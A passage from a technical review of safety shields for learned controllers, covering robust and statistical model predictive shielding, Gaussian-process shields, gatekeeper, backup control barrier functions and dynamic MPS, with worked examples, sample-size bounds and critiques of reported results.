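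The derivation also understates the *VC dimension*, a measure of how flexible a family of shapes is. It uses n for boxes in n dimensions, but the standard value is 2n, which would nearly double the required number of simulations.

A simpler argument needs far fewer. A future state can miss the box only by lying above the largest sample or below the smallest one in some variable. Bounding the risk on each of these 2n sides separately gives the textbook condition

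K ≥ (2n/p) ln(2n/δ),

or about 5,300 simulations for the same values of p and δ. With 1,500 simulations, the miss probability is at most 3.6% per box. Even so, the total over 21 boxes could reach 75%.

### What robust MPS guarantees

Li and Bastani's theorem covers one step. If the fallback has a high enough chance of success now, then with high confidence the shield's next action preserves that chance. They acknowledge that this does not ensure safety indefinitely. They also say that no stronger guarantee is possible under their assumptions, because a large enough disturbance could occur at any step.

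The chance of success in the theorem is best read as an average over the possible values of the next disturbance. Suppose a fallback succeeds 99% of the time because one disturbance in a hundred makes a crash unavoidable. If that disturbance occurs, the system reaches a state from which it cannot recover. The theorem does not rule this out, and over a long run there are many steps at which it could happen.

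To make the method faster, Li and Bastani also took two shortcuts that break the guarantee. They computed the boxes once, from a single starting state, and reused them everywhere. They also estimated the invariant region from long simulations, without proving that the system would stay in it. A third change, keeping the reference trajectory further from the limits, does not weaken the guarantee and gives the fallback a better chance of passing the check.

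The shield was tested in simulation on a cart-pole and on two particles moving among random obstacles. One of the particles had to steer like a car. Random disturbances of up to 0.01 acted on the velocities. Each task was run in 50 scenarios with three random seeds.

Robust MPS had no safety violations in any of the three tasks. The learned policy alone was often unsafe, and ordinary MPS was only slightly safer. Even these small disturbances therefore removed most of ordinary MPS's protection. For the steering particle, the hardest of the three tasks, robust MPS reduced the probability of reaching the goal by about 20%.

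Li and Bastani also tried a version whose backup policy used a linear approximation of the dynamics. This version was just as safe, but it reached the goal much less often on the two nonlinear tasks, because the backup policy could recover from fewer states and had to take over more often.

If each task had 150 independent runs, zero violations would still be compatible with a failure rate of about 2% per run. The disturbances in these tests were also bounded, so a shield based on worst-case bounds could in principle have guaranteed safety indefinitely.

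### Statistical shielding

A shield can count how many complete runs of the backup policy succeed, instead of fitting a box at each step. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Statistical Model Predictive Shielding*, Bastani, Li and Xu (2021) combine sampling with an analysis of linear systems to check whether the backup policy is safe from a given state. They prove that the resulting shield is safe with high probability.

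Goodall and Belardinelli report the number of samples this takes as

K ≥ ln(1/δ) / ln(1/(1 − p)) + 1,

where p is now the permitted probability that the whole fallback fails. The formula is easy to justify for a check that accepts an action only if every simulated fallback succeeds. If the true failure probability were greater than p, the chance of K successes in a row would be less than (1 − p)ᴷ. With K this large, that chance is below δ.

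The number does not depend on how many variables the state has, an advantage over grid methods. It grows quickly as the permitted risk falls. With δ at 1%, the shield needs:

| Permitted failure probability p | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated fallbacks | 460 | 4,600 | 46,000 | 460,000 |

Goodall and Belardinelli give 46,000 samples for a risk of 0.001%, but by their formula that number corresponds to a risk of 0.01%. Increasing confidence takes far fewer extra simulations than lowering risk. Reducing δ from 1% to one in a million only triples the number of simulations.

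Risk adds up over many steps. To keep the total below 1% over 1,000 steps, a designer who divides it equally can allow only 0.001% per step. The shield then has to simulate 460,000 fallbacks before each action. Each check also has a chance δ of wrongly approving an action, so a guarantee for the whole run has to account for that chance at every check.

### Learning the dynamics while the shield runs

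Sampling a fallback requires a simulator. Goodall and Belardinelli instead let the shield learn the dynamics from the system's experience. They use *Gaussian processes*, statistical models that predict an outcome and estimate the uncertainty of that prediction. The uncertainty is larger in states far from the recorded data.

The shield still needs a good deal in advance:

- a linear backup policy
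- a terminal safe set that this policy never leaves, whatever the disturbances and sensor noise
- a known bound on the disturbances
- the size of the sensor noise
- starting states inside the terminal safe set.

In their experiments, Goodall and Belardinelli derived the backup policies from the simulators' own equations or from linear approximations of them. They also used the equations to construct the terminal safe sets for several tasks. The shield thus had to learn how the system behaves outside a region already analysed with a model.

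The second requirement also conflicts with the assumed sensor noise. The noise is normally distributed, so a measurement can be wrong by any amount, and the linear backup policy reacts to the measurement. A large enough error could make the policy push the system out of the set. This would be extremely rare with noise this small, but it means the set is not strictly invariant.

To check an action, the shield starts from the measured state and its sensor uncertainty and predicts the mean and covariance of the state after the learned action. It then repeats this for each step of the backup policy. The covariance describes how uncertain each variable is and how the uncertainties are related. The exact distribution soon becomes too complicated to calculate, so at each step the shield replaces it with a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance.

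Each prediction becomes an ellipsoid that extends z standard deviations from the mean. The shield accepts the action if all the ellipsoids lie within the safe states and the last one lies inside the terminal safe set. With a permitted risk of 0.01%, z is about 3.7. In the one-variable system, where the limit is 10, a predicted mean of 8 passes with a standard deviation of 0.5, because the ellipsoid ends at 9.9. With a standard deviation of 0.6, it ends at 10.2 and the shield rejects the action, though more data can make the same action acceptable later.

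This calculation is faster than sampling when the permitted risk is low. On the cart-pole with a 100-step fallback, choosing an action took 6.5 seconds with the calculation and 116 seconds with 5,000 samples from an approximate version of the same model. If these are times for a single decision, both methods are far too slow to balance a real pole.

### The bound for the Gaussian-process shield

Let p_t be the risk that the shield permits at step t. Goodall and Belardinelli prove that the system stays safe throughout a run of T steps with probability at least 1 − (p₀ + p₁ + … + p_T). The proof adds up the risks, so the steps don't have to be independent. With a risk of 0.01% per step, the bound is about 98% for 200 steps and 90% for 1,000. They give these figures for most of their tasks, although they state the risk as 0.001%.

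The same theorem can cover unlimited time if the risk permitted at each step falls quickly enough. Goodall and Belardinelli suggest p_t = p/((t + 1)²π²), whose sum is less than p however long the run lasts. The ellipsoids must then keep growing, but slowly. For a total risk of 1%, z rises from about 3 at the first step to about 8 after a million steps.

The risk must fall, and the backup policy must also be able to keep the system in the terminal safe set with certainty once the system gets there, which is why the disturbances must be bounded. If the backup policy had a fixed risk of failure at every step, that risk would build up no matter how strict the shield became.

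The bound also requires that the ellipsoids leave out no more probability than the permitted risk, and the proof has two gaps here. First, an ellipsoid of the same relative size leaves out more of the distribution in higher dimensions. A z of 3.7 leaves out 0.01% on each side in one dimension, but about 0.8% in total in four. Second, a fallback succeeds only if it is safe at every step, so the risks at each step have to be added, as Li and Bastani do for their boxes. The proof instead applies the permitted risk to each ellipsoid separately and treats it as the risk for the whole fallback.

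A designer can close both gaps with larger ellipsoids. For four variables, a 20-step fallback and a total risk of 0.01%, z would have to be about 5.5. This would make the shield more restrictive, and the original choice may be adequate in practice because a state can fall outside its ellipsoid without violating a constraint.

The guarantee also assumes that the Gaussian processes' uncertainty estimates are correct, which the theorem takes to hold with probability 1 − δ, and that the true distributions are close to normal. Goodall and Belardinelli tested for normality with 5,000 samples per step. The cart-pole distributions passed at most of the steps they list, but on one obstacle task 13 of 21 steps failed. The deviations were small, and large samples make small deviations easy to detect. A more serious problem is that the guarantee depends on events with a probability of 0.01%, which occur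 on average only 0.5 times in 5,000 samples.

### Results of the Gaussian-process shield

By the end of training, the shield matched MPS's measured safety probability of 1.000 on all ten simulated tasks. Its test was harder than MPS's because it had to learn the dynamics and handle sensor noise in every task and disturbances in nine.

Goodall and Belardinelli also report that, among the perfectly safe methods, theirs had the highest average return on five tasks and tied for the highest on two more, including the hopping robot.

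The end-of-training scores leave out the period when the models were still inaccurate. Goodall and Belardinelli observed temporary safety violations early in training, before the Gaussian processes had enough data to estimate their uncertainty well. The learning algorithm also starts with random experience, and the theorem does not cover how the system gathers it.

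## How the switching rule affects conservatism

MPS accepts an action only if the backup policy could safely take over one step later. A shield with the same backup policy and terminal safe set but a different switching rule will refuse different actions. Kim and colleagues compare MPS with two alternatives. *Gatekeeper* searches for the latest time at which the backup policy could still take over. A *backup control barrier function* adjusts the proposed action just enough to keep the system in recoverable states, rather than switching between controllers.

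### One switching time or many

Suppose the car is 21 metres from the wall at speed 6. Its learned policy would hold that speed for one step, then brake by 2 per step and stop 3 metres short of the wall. The backup policy brakes by only 1 per step.

A shield can simulate the learned policy for some number of steps and the backup policy after that. Kim and colleagues call the combined path a *candidate trajectory* and the moment of the change the *switching time*. A candidate is *valid* if all its states are safe and it ends in the terminal safe set. The car has these candidates:

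| Steps before the switch | State at the switch | Metres the backup needs | Metres left | Valid? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (15, 6) | 21 | 15 | no |
| 2 | (9, 4) | 10 | 9 | no |
| 3 | (5, 2) | 3 | 5 | yes |
| 4 | (3, 0) | 0 | 3 | yes |

MPS tests only the first row, so it overrides the learned policy and brakes by 1, even though the learned policy's plan was safe. Gatekeeper can test all four rows and lets the learned policy continue.

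Agrawal, Chen and Panagou (2022), in *gatekeeper*, introduced the method for robots that discover their surroundings as they move. At each update, it proceeds as follows:

1. Set the switching time to the longest value allowed, the search horizon T_H.
2. Simulate the learned policy up to the switching time and the backup policy from there to the terminal safe set.
3. If this candidate is valid, commit to it and stop searching.
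4. Otherwise, try the next shorter switching time.
5. If no candidate is valid, keep following the last committed trajectory.

The search covers a single number, the switching time, so it is much easier than planning every action. Agrawal and colleagues tried ten switching times per update, and the median search took 3.4 milliseconds. They could not work upwards from the shortest time and stop at the first failure because, as the table shows, a switch can fail after one or two steps but succeed later.

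### What a late switch depends on

After MPS accepts an action, the backup policy can safely take over at the next step, whatever action the learned policy proposes then. Gatekeeper does not guarantee this. When the car reaches (15, 6), for example, gentle braking would take it into the wall. The car is safe only if it brakes by 2 on each of the next two steps, as the learned policy did in the simulation.

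Let T_S be the certified switching time and Δt the interval between updates. If the model is exact and the learned policy is deterministic, then after one interval the system is in the state that the candidate trajectory predicted. If the learned policy runs for another T_S − Δt and the backup policy then takes over, the system follows the rest of that trajectory, which stays safe and ends in the terminal safe set. The old certificate, shortened by one interval, is therefore still valid. Once the remaining time reaches zero, the backup policy takes over from a state where it has already succeeded in simulation.

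Kim and colleagues use this fact to save computation. When an update doesn't include a new search, their version of gatekeeper subtracts Δt from the stored switching time and keeps using the learned policy.

The argument fails if the learned policy acts differently than it did in simulation. A policy in training may choose actions at random, or an update may have changed it since the last check. Suppose it proposes to accelerate at (15, 6). The next state would be (9, 7), from which no braking can prevent a crash, so every candidate that starts with this action is invalid. If the shield used the backup policy, the car would move to (9, 5) and then hit the wall, because the backup policy brakes too gently. The shield has to brake by 2, as the learned policy did in the earlier simulation.

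The shield must therefore store the whole committed trajectory, including the learned policy's part, and be able to execute it after the learned policy has changed its proposal. The original gatekeeper uses a tracking controller to follow the stored trajectory. Its safety proof uses the same induction as the proof for the predictive safety filter's stored plan, because the system always follows either a newly checked trajectory or the rest of one checked earlier. *Enabling Safety for Aerial Robots* (2025), an overview of this work, gives the same reason why a robot can always follow its committed trajectory safely.

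Kim and colleagues' version applies the learned policy's current action whenever a positive switching time is certified, and the backup policy's action otherwise. This is sound under their assumptions, which include an exact model and a learned policy that is a fixed function of the state. For a policy that explores at random, a designer needs the stored trajectory.

Storing the trajectory also preserves a certificate that the search might miss. If the update interval is not a multiple of the spacing between tested switching times, the shortened certificate's switching time can fall between two of them, and the search may not find it.

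Agrawal and colleagues keep the old trajectory safe when obstacles move or the sensors reveal new ones by checking each candidate against the region the robot knows to be safe. That region must exclude anything that could later turn out to be unsafe.

Agrawal and colleagues also allow for bounded disturbances, with a tracking controller that keeps the system inside a tube around the committed trajectory. Checking that this tube contains only safe states is enough for safety. But the system may drift to the edge of the tube, where the tube around any new candidate may overlap the unsafe states. The shield would then reject every new candidate, and the system would follow its old trajectory into the terminal safe set and stay there, ending the mission. To leave room for the next candidate, Agrawal and colleagues check a wider tube than safety alone requires. Their theorem proves that the system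 remains safe, but not that a new candidate will always be available.

Gatekeeper also has to predict the learned policy's actions over the whole search horizon, whereas MPS can check a proposed action without predicting what the learned policy would do next. Gatekeeper must predict camera images too if the policy reacts to them.

### Backup control barrier functions

The third filter works in continuous time. From the current state x, it simulates the backup policy for a time T. Let φ_τ(x) be the predicted state after τ seconds. The function h_C measures the safety margin and is at least 0 exactly in the safe states. The function h_S does the same for the terminal safe set. The backup control barrier function is the smallest margin found in the simulation:

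h(x) = min{ h_C(φ_τ(x)) for all τ from 0 to T, and h_S(φ_T(x)) }.

A state is recoverable exactly when h(x) is at least 0. This sign convention is the opposite of the one used for the predictive control barrier function in the section on optimisation.

The filter applies the action u that minimises ‖u − u_L‖², where u_L is the proposed action, subject to these constraints:

- (rate of change of h_C at φ_τ) + α(h_C at φ_τ) ≥ 0, for every τ from 0 to T
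- (rate of change of h_S at φ_T) + α(h_S at φ_T) ≥ 0.

The rates depend on the action, because an action that differs from the backup policy's shifts the whole simulated path. Because the function α is increasing and equals 0 at 0, the constraints allow a large margin to shrink quickly but prevent a margin of zero from shrinking. If the action enters the dynamics linearly, the constraints are linear in the action u, and the problem is a *quadratic program*, a type of convex optimisation problem that computers solve quickly.

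*Backup Control Barrier Functions* works out the function for a vehicle that must stop before a fixed point. With hard braking as the backup, h is the distance to that point minus the stopping distance, v²/(2a), where a is the maximum braking rate. Suppose a car can accelerate or brake at up to 2 metres per second squared and is moving at 4 metres per second, so it needs 4 metres to stop. With α(h) = 0.5h, the constraints allow the following:

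| Metres to the wall | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest acceleration allowed | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 |

The filter forbids acceleration at 12 metres, three times the stopping distance, and requires half-strength braking at 8 metres. MPS with frequent updates would allow full acceleration at 8 metres and apply full braking later. A steeper α brings the filter closer to MPS. With α(h) = 2h, the car may still accelerate at 2 metres per second squared at 8 metres.

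The quadratic program has a solution in every recoverable state because the backup policy's own action meets both constraints. If the system follows the backup policy, it stays on the simulated path, so the state predicted for any fixed future moment does not change. The rate in the first constraint is therefore zero, and the constraint holds because α of a non-negative margin is non-negative. The second constraint holds because the backup policy keeps the system in the terminal safe set and the designer chooses α to suit that policy.

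In practice, the filter enforces the first constraint only at sample points along the path, so *Disturbance-Robust Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2024) tightens it by a constant to ensure that the original constraint also holds between those points.

The many constraints account for most of the computing time. For a car model with three state variables, *Backup Control Barrier Functions* reports 1.4 milliseconds for the simulation and 3.6 for the quadratic program. For a quadrotor with sixteen state variables, the simulation takes 4.9 milliseconds and the quadratic program takes 28.3.

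*Blended* filters avoid the quadratic program. In *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026), which concerns the VISTA F-16 jet, the filter mixes the operator's action with the backup policy's action according to the barrier function's value. The backup policy has full control at the boundary of the recoverable set, and the operator has control far inside it.

### Comparing the filter-inactive sets

Kim and colleagues compare the filters by their *filter-inactive sets*, the states in which each filter passes the learned policy's action unchanged. Let V(T_S) denote the set of states from which the candidate with switching time T_S is valid. The filter-inactive set of MPS is V(Δt), because MPS tests only a switch after one interval. Gatekeeper passes the action if the candidate is valid for any positive switching time up to T_H, so its filter-inactive set is the union of V(T_S) over 0 < T_S ≤ T_H.

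If the search horizon is at least one interval, V(Δt) is one of the sets in that union, so gatekeeper passes the action in every state where MPS does. Kim and colleagues conclude that MPS is a special case of gatekeeper. In some states, such as the car at (21, 6), only gatekeeper passes the action.

This result compares the two filters' decisions in the same state. It does not prove that gatekeeper intervenes less often over a whole run, because the two filters lead the system to different states. By allowing a less cautious approach, gatekeeper may let the system reach a state where the filter has to intervene for longer.

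The relation to the barrier method is weaker. Kim and colleagues prove that gatekeeper passes the learned action at every *interior* point of the barrier filter's inactive set. These are the points around which the barrier filter also passes the learned action in all nearby recoverable states. The proof has three steps:

1. Starting from an interior point, the system remains in this neighbourhood for some short time.
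2. During that time the barrier filter changes nothing, so the system moves exactly as it would under the learned policy alone. The barrier filter keeps the system in recoverable states, so this path stays within them.
3. At the end of the short time, the system is in a recoverable state, and the backup policy can take over. Gatekeeper therefore has a valid positive switching time.

At a boundary point, the second step can fail. Suppose the car is 4 metres from the wall at 4 metres per second, and the learned policy brakes at exactly 2 metres per second squared in this state but slightly less in every state that follows. The barrier filter passes the action here. But running the learned policy for any positive time would make a crash unavoidable, so gatekeeper switches to the backup policy immediately.

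The proof also requires gatekeeper to consider arbitrarily short switching times. Implementations test only multiples of Δt, and the switching time in the proof may be shorter than Δt. An implemented gatekeeper could then refuse an action that the barrier filter passes, even at an interior point.

### Judging safety by the backup manoeuvre

All three filters can reject a learned policy that would have stayed safe on its own, because they assess the fallback rather than what would happen if the learned policy continued. Kim and colleagues call this *safety evaluation on backup*. MPS checks whether the backup manoeuvre would work one interval from now, and the barrier method limits how fast the margins along that manoeuvre may shrink. Both filters intervene if the manoeuvre would hit an obstacle that the learned policy would have passed safely.

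Kim and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that can accelerate at up to 0.5 metres per second squared along each axis. A round obstacle sits at the origin. The proposed controller steers to a line 2 metres to one side of the origin, and the backup policy steers to a line 2 metres to the other. If the robot approaches at 2 metres per second, the backup manoeuvre may cut across the obstacle even though the proposed route goes round it. Gatekeeper can postpone the switch until the robot is past the obstacle, and in the simulations it accepted the proposed controller in a visibly larger region than the other two.

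A later switch helps only where the backup policy cannot recover the system from some state in the viability kernel. Suppose it can recover from all of them. If an action has a valid candidate, however late the switch, the next state lies in the kernel. The backup policy can recover from that state, so MPS would also accept the action. For the car facing a fixed wall with hard braking as its backup, the two filters make the same decisions if the horizon is long enough.

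Some practical backup policies have a recoverable set almost as large as the kernel. In a lane-keeping example, *Backup Control Barrier Functions* compared the recoverable set with a grid computation of the kernel and found that the two nearly matched for a backup policy that brought the car to a stop and steered aggressively. Gatekeeper would have little to gain in that example, but it has more to gain when a designer can supply only a crude backup policy.

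Gatekeeper still depends on the backup manoeuvre, because every candidate must end with one. For the car at (21, 6), it can accept the action only if its search horizon is at least three steps. With two, it would reject the action just as MPS does. Kim and colleagues warn that a short search horizon or a coarse set of switching times can make the two filters almost indistinguishable.

### The hallway and highway tests

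Kim and colleagues tested the filters in two simulations. In each, all the filters used the same backup policy. In the first simulation, the robot had to travel along a narrow hallway while an obstacle as wide as the hallway repeatedly swept through it. The obstacle moved at 3 metres per second and the robot at 1.5 at most. The backup policy was the retreat to the side pocket described earlier. Gatekeeper could postpone the switch by up to 10 seconds.

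In the second case, a car drove at 10 metres per second along a clear lane of a five-lane highway. The backup policy moved it to an empty lane farther across, but another vehicle occupied the lane in between. The search horizon was 6 seconds.

The results are averages over five trials, each with a random starting condition for the robot or car. "Kept" is the share of time the filter left the proposed controller in charge.

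| Filter | Hallway: kept | Hallway: reached the goal | Hallway: computing time | Highway: kept | Highway: computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier function | 28.8% | no | 10.33 ms | 60.8% | 27.90 ms |
| MPS | 55.3% | no | 1.31 ms | 67.5% | 2.64 ms |
| Gatekeeper | 87.5% | yes | 10.86 ms | 100% | 3.63 ms |
| Gatekeeper, parallel search | 87.5% | yes | 1.30 ms | 100% | 2.97 ms |

In the hallway, MPS and the barrier filter sent the robot back to the pocket each time the obstacle approached. The robot stayed safe but never reached the goal. Under gatekeeper, the robot hid from the obstacle once and then left the pocket when a later switch was valid. Wherever MPS would not have let it continue, the robot's safety under gatekeeper depended on its controller continuing as predicted.

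On the highway, the car reached the goal with every filter, but MPS and the barrier filter made it change lanes unnecessarily. Gatekeeper's certified switching time averaged 6.00 seconds, the longest allowed, so the first candidate it tried was almost always valid and its sequential search took only slightly longer than MPS. In the hallway, Gatekeeper had up to 100 positive switching times to try, and testing them in parallel removed the extra delay.

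These results show that postponing the switch can decide whether a robot completes its task, but they are weaker evidence of how often that happens. Each scenario had only five trials, and both layouts favour gatekeeper because an obstacle often blocked the only backup manoeuvre while the proposed route was clear. A second backup policy, such as staying in the current lane, might have helped MPS on the highway. Dimitra Panagou, who helped develop gatekeeper, is also an author of the comparison.

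The proposed controllers were conventional feedback and planning controllers, so their future actions were easy to simulate. The tests did not include a neural network trained by reinforcement learning or a policy that departed from its predicted behaviour.

The share of time kept also counts a small correction by the barrier filter the same as a complete takeover by MPS, so it can overstate how much a barrier filter that makes many slight changes disturbs the task. In the hallway, however, the barrier filter still failed to reach the goal.

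### The wildfire and quadrotor experiments

The original gatekeeper experiments used a harder environment, in which the safe states shrink over time. Agrawal and colleagues simulated a helicopter flying round a spreading wildfire with an initial perimeter of 16 kilometres. The helicopter was supposed to stay 100 metres from the fire and fly at 15 metres per second for 50 minutes. It received a thermal image of the fire within a 1-kilometre range only once every ten seconds. The only information the controllers had about how the fire would spread was its maximum speed, 8 kilometres per hour. The backup policy flew the helicopter straight away from the fire.

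They compared gatekeeper with the planner on its own, with a blended backup filter, and with FASTER, a planner that keeps each trajectory inside a corridor of safe space:

| Controller | Closest distance to the fire | Mean distance | Mean speed | Median computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner alone | 32 m inside the fire | 98 m | 15.1 m/s | 27 ms |
| FASTER | 40 m | 101 m | 12.6 m/s | 79 ms |
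| Blended backup filter | 81 m | 240 m | 10.1 m/s | 0.9 ms |
| Gatekeeper | 49 m | 108 m | 14.9 m/s | 3.4 ms |

FASTER kept the helicopter out of the flames but let it fly into a pocket that the fire then closed. Agrawal and colleagues attribute this to FASTER's finite planning horizon, which is the weakness of plain lookahead. Gatekeeper could not guarantee a way out of the pocket, so it kept the helicopter from entering.

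The blended filter was safe but slow, and it kept the helicopter more than twice as far from the fire as intended. The desired direction was along the fire's edge and the backup direction was away from it, so any mixture of the two took the helicopter off its route. Gatekeeper followed the planner's trajectory without blending in the backup until it had to switch. It clearly did better here, but the comparison covers only one fire, and Agrawal and colleagues had to adapt both rival methods to a task neither was designed for. They also tested gatekeeper on a real quadrotor that sensed nearby obstacles during flight.

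### Choosing the switching time by its cost

The latest valid switch is not always the best one. A drone that flies straight at an obstacle until the last moment may need a long detour, while an earlier turn would have kept it closer to its route. Agrawal and Panagou (2025), in *Online Safety under Multiple Constraints and Input Bounds using gatekeeper*, therefore let the designer choose a cost function L that is zero when the system follows the planned trajectory exactly and positive otherwise. Gatekeeper then picks the valid candidate with the smallest total cost over the search horizon. If L is simply 1 whenever the system is off the plan, this usually amounts to the old rule of switching as late as possible.

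The total cost also limits how far the candidate can be from the best possible trajectory. Before the switching time t_s, the candidate follows the plan and costs nothing. If the update takes place at time t_k, its whole cost is

B = ∫ L dt, from t_s to t_k + T_H.

No trajectory has a negative cost, so the best safe trajectory's cost is at most B below the candidate's. The shield can calculate B while the system runs. If B is small, the candidate is nearly optimal. A large B is inconclusive because, if an obstacle blocks the planned route, every safe trajectory has to deviate and B is large even for the best one.

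Agrawal and Panagou tested this version on three simulated aircraft flying in formation among 24 weapon engagement zones. The terminal safe set was the leader's path, which a planner had computed in advance to avoid every zone. Resting points would not have worked because the aircraft could not stop: their minimum speed was 0.8 units and their maximum was 1. A follower's backup manoeuvre was to take the shortest safe route to the leader's path and then follow it. The path is invariant only until it ends, and the tests ignored collisions between aircraft.

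*Autonomy Architectures for Safe Planning in Unknown Environments Under Budget Constraints* (2025) adapts the terminal condition to limited resources. A valid candidate must reach a place where the robot can renew its budget, such as a charging station for a battery-powered drone.

In the formation test, only gatekeeper kept all the aircraft out of the zones. It computed the whole flight in 3.61 seconds, while repeated trajectory optimisation with IPOPT took 302.65 seconds and deviated from the plan by a similar amount. The 3.61 seconds exclude planning the leader's path, which took about 13 seconds.

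A control barrier function method took 9.49 seconds and also entered the zones. It applied barrier constraints directly to the zone boundaries, without checking that the aircraft could turn tightly enough to satisfy them. Its failure is therefore not evidence about how a backup control barrier function, which simulates a backup policy, would perform.

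## What the shield costs in task performance and learning

How much a shield reduces task performance depends on how often it overrides the learned policy and what the system does next. Bastani requires a shield to keep the system safe but allows suboptimal behaviour. His backup policy brings a robot to rest regardless of where it was going. *Beyond Terminal Constraints* (2026) warns that a learned policy that doesn't account for safety can trigger the backup often and perform poorly as a result.

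### How a blocked agent stops learning

Banerjee and colleagues tested MPS on a simulated task in which a robot must reach a goal surrounded by two thick circular walls, one inside the other. Each wall rotates and has one opening, so the robot must time its passage through both. When the half-trained policy tries to enter the first opening, the shield blocks its action and the backup policy moves the robot back outside.

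The robot therefore gathers no experience beyond the wall. The policy cannot learn how to cross that space or how much reward is available there, so it keeps making similar attempts. In most runs, the robot still could not get past the first wall at the end of training.

More training can even increase the number of interventions. As the policy explores less and heads more directly for the goal, obstacles block it more often, and the shield has to stop it each time.

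### Recovery regret

Banerjee and colleagues measure the direct loss with *recovery regret*. Let V\*(x) be the largest total reward the system can earn from state x, where a reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γᵗ for a discount factor γ below 1. Let Q\*(x, u) be the total if the system takes action u at x and acts optimally afterwards. A backup action at x loses V\*(x) − Q\*(x, π_backup(x)).

Recovery regret is the average of this loss over the states the shielded system visits, where a visit at step t has weight (1 − γ)γᵗ. The loss is zero wherever the learned policy keeps control.

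For example, a robot faces an obstacle with a goal behind it. It can reach the goal in three steps, earning a reward of 10 on the last step. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, the value of its state is 0.9² × 10 = 8.1. The backup policy keeps the robot still, which delays the reward by one step, so the backup action has a value of 0.9 × 8.1 = 7.29 and each intervention loses 0.81.

Suppose the learned policy proposes once to drive into the obstacle and then goes around it. The single intervention has weight 0.1, so the recovery regret is 0.081. If the policy proposes this at every step, the robot stays in place forever and the recovery regret is 0.81. Dividing by 1 − γ gives the total reward lost, which is 0.81 in the first case and 8.1, all the reward the robot could have earned, in the second.

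Recovery regret does not count the learned policy's own mistakes or the experience the robot misses. In the task with the rotating walls, the missed experience caused the lasting damage.

### Planning a better recovery

*Dynamic model predictive shielding* (DMPS), which Banerjee and colleagues introduced in 2024, keeps the MPS check but replaces the response to a refusal:

1. Run the MPS check on the learned policy's action, and execute the action if it passes.
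2. Otherwise, search for short plans in which every predicted state is recoverable under the backup policy.
3. Choose the plan that maximises R(x₀, u₀) + γR(x₁, u₁) + … + γⁿ⁻¹R(xₙ₋₁, uₙ₋₁) + γⁿQ(xₙ, uₙ).
4. Execute the first action of that plan, then start again from the next state.
5. If the search finds no plan, execute the backup policy's action.

R is the reward for one step. Q estimates all later reward, and the learning algorithm already produces this estimate while training the policy. In one illustration, two routes round an obstacle earn the same reward within the planning horizon, but beyond it, one route crosses a puddle that lowers the reward. Q is therefore higher for the dry route. A predictive safety filter would make the smallest change to the proposed action, whichever route that led to.

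The MPS safety proof still holds, because planned actions, like accepted ones, lead to recoverable states. An error in Q can therefore make a plan slow or pointless, but not unsafe. For safety, only the first planned state must be recoverable, because the shield checks again at the next step.

Banerjee and colleagues use *Monte Carlo tree search*, which grows a tree of possible futures from the current state. At each state it expands, the search samples ten actions and discards those that lead to unrecoverable states. It then extends the paths that look most rewarding or that it has rarely tried. The search expands 100 states and plans five steps ahead.

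This search can miss a plan that exists. If only 5% of the possible actions lead to recoverable states, there is a 60% chance that ten random samples all miss them, in which case the backup policy takes over.

### The bound on regret

Let B be the largest error in Q at any state the system can reach in n steps. Let ε_m be the most by which a search with m samples falls short of the best plan available to it. The planned action then loses at most 2Bγⁿ + ε_m, for these reasons:

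1. The action's true value is at least the plan's rewards plus γⁿQ\*(xₙ, uₙ), since the system could act optimally after the plan.
2. Using the estimate Q in place of Q\* changes that total by at most Bγⁿ.
3. The search chose a plan whose estimated total is at most ε_m below that of the truly optimal plan.
4. The estimated total of the optimal plan is at most Bγⁿ below its true value, V\*(x).

Banerjee and colleagues assume that the planner eventually finds a plan if one exists and that its plans approach the best one as m grows. The term ε_m then goes to zero, and recovery regret is of order γⁿ if B is bounded. B is bounded if rewards are bounded, Q is continuous, and the states and actions form a closed and bounded set. For unbounded state spaces, they prove a slightly weaker bound of order nγⁿ under smoothness conditions.

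The bound falls exponentially with the planning horizon, but it can fall slowly. With γ = 0.99, a common choice, γ⁵ is 0.95, and the factor takes 230 steps to fall to 0.1. A five-step planner with that discount factor therefore depends mainly on an accurate Q.

Point 3 also assumes that the planner may choose the optimal plan, which requires every state in that plan to be recoverable. For example, if the car's backup policy brakes by only 1 per step, the planner can never choose to accelerate at (20, 5), even if braking hard afterwards would make that action safe. A longer horizon doesn't change this. DMPS avoids the backup's needless stops, but it cannot enter states from which the backup would fail.

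### Results on 13 tasks

Banerjee and colleagues compared DMPS with MPS and other methods on 13 simulated tasks, with five random seeds each. Five tasks had a static environment. The other eight combined four layouts of moving obstacles with two kinds of robot, one that can accelerate in any direction and one with two independently driven wheels. The table gives averages per episode after training on these eight:

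| Task | Interventions, DMPS | Interventions, MPS | Return, DMPS | Return, MPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any direction: moving obstacles | 9.3 | 144.1 | 13.2 | −1.3 |
| Any direction: one rotating wall | 0.1 | 0.2 | 11.6 | 11.6 |
| Any direction: two walls | 4.5 | 28.3 | 12.7 | 11.5 |
| Any direction: two thick walls | 24.2 | 239.8 | 13.0 | −0.9 |
| Two wheels: moving obstacles | 105.2 | 144.9 | 7.4 | 6.3 |
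| Two wheels: one rotating wall | 3.1 | 7.4 | 11.5 | 11.4 |
| Two wheels: two walls | 5.5 | 52.5 | 13.1 | 10.9 |
| Two wheels: two thick walls | 18.4 | 106.2 | 13.0 | 8.5 |

The paper claims that DMPS has 76% fewer interventions than MPS, which matches the means in its table, about 21 for DMPS and 90 for MPS. The means given in its text, 24.7 and 124.1, would make the reduction 80%. The paper also claims 29% higher returns, but averaged over all 13 tasks, MPS's return is 29% lower than DMPS's, which makes DMPS's return about 41% higher than MPS's. Both return percentages come from averaging tasks with different reward scales, so the results for individual tasks are more informative.

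The advantage is largest where the obstacles leave little room. With one rotating wall, the two methods have almost the same return. For the two-wheeled robot among moving obstacles, the differences are no larger than the variation between seeds, and DMPS still intervenes 105 times per episode.

On the static tasks, neither shield intervened after training. DMPS and MPS tied on both road tasks, and MPS did better at driving a weak car up a hill, with a return of 85.1 against 81.2 for DMPS. DMPS did better on the two tasks with a fixed obstacle, although the MPS results on one of them varied greatly between seeds.

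MPS and DMPS use the same test for recoverable states, so MPS would have accepted every planned action that DMPS executed. The MPS agent could therefore have taken a route through the thick walls too. It failed because it never learned that route, whereas the planner took the DMPS agent through the openings and gave it experience of the other side.

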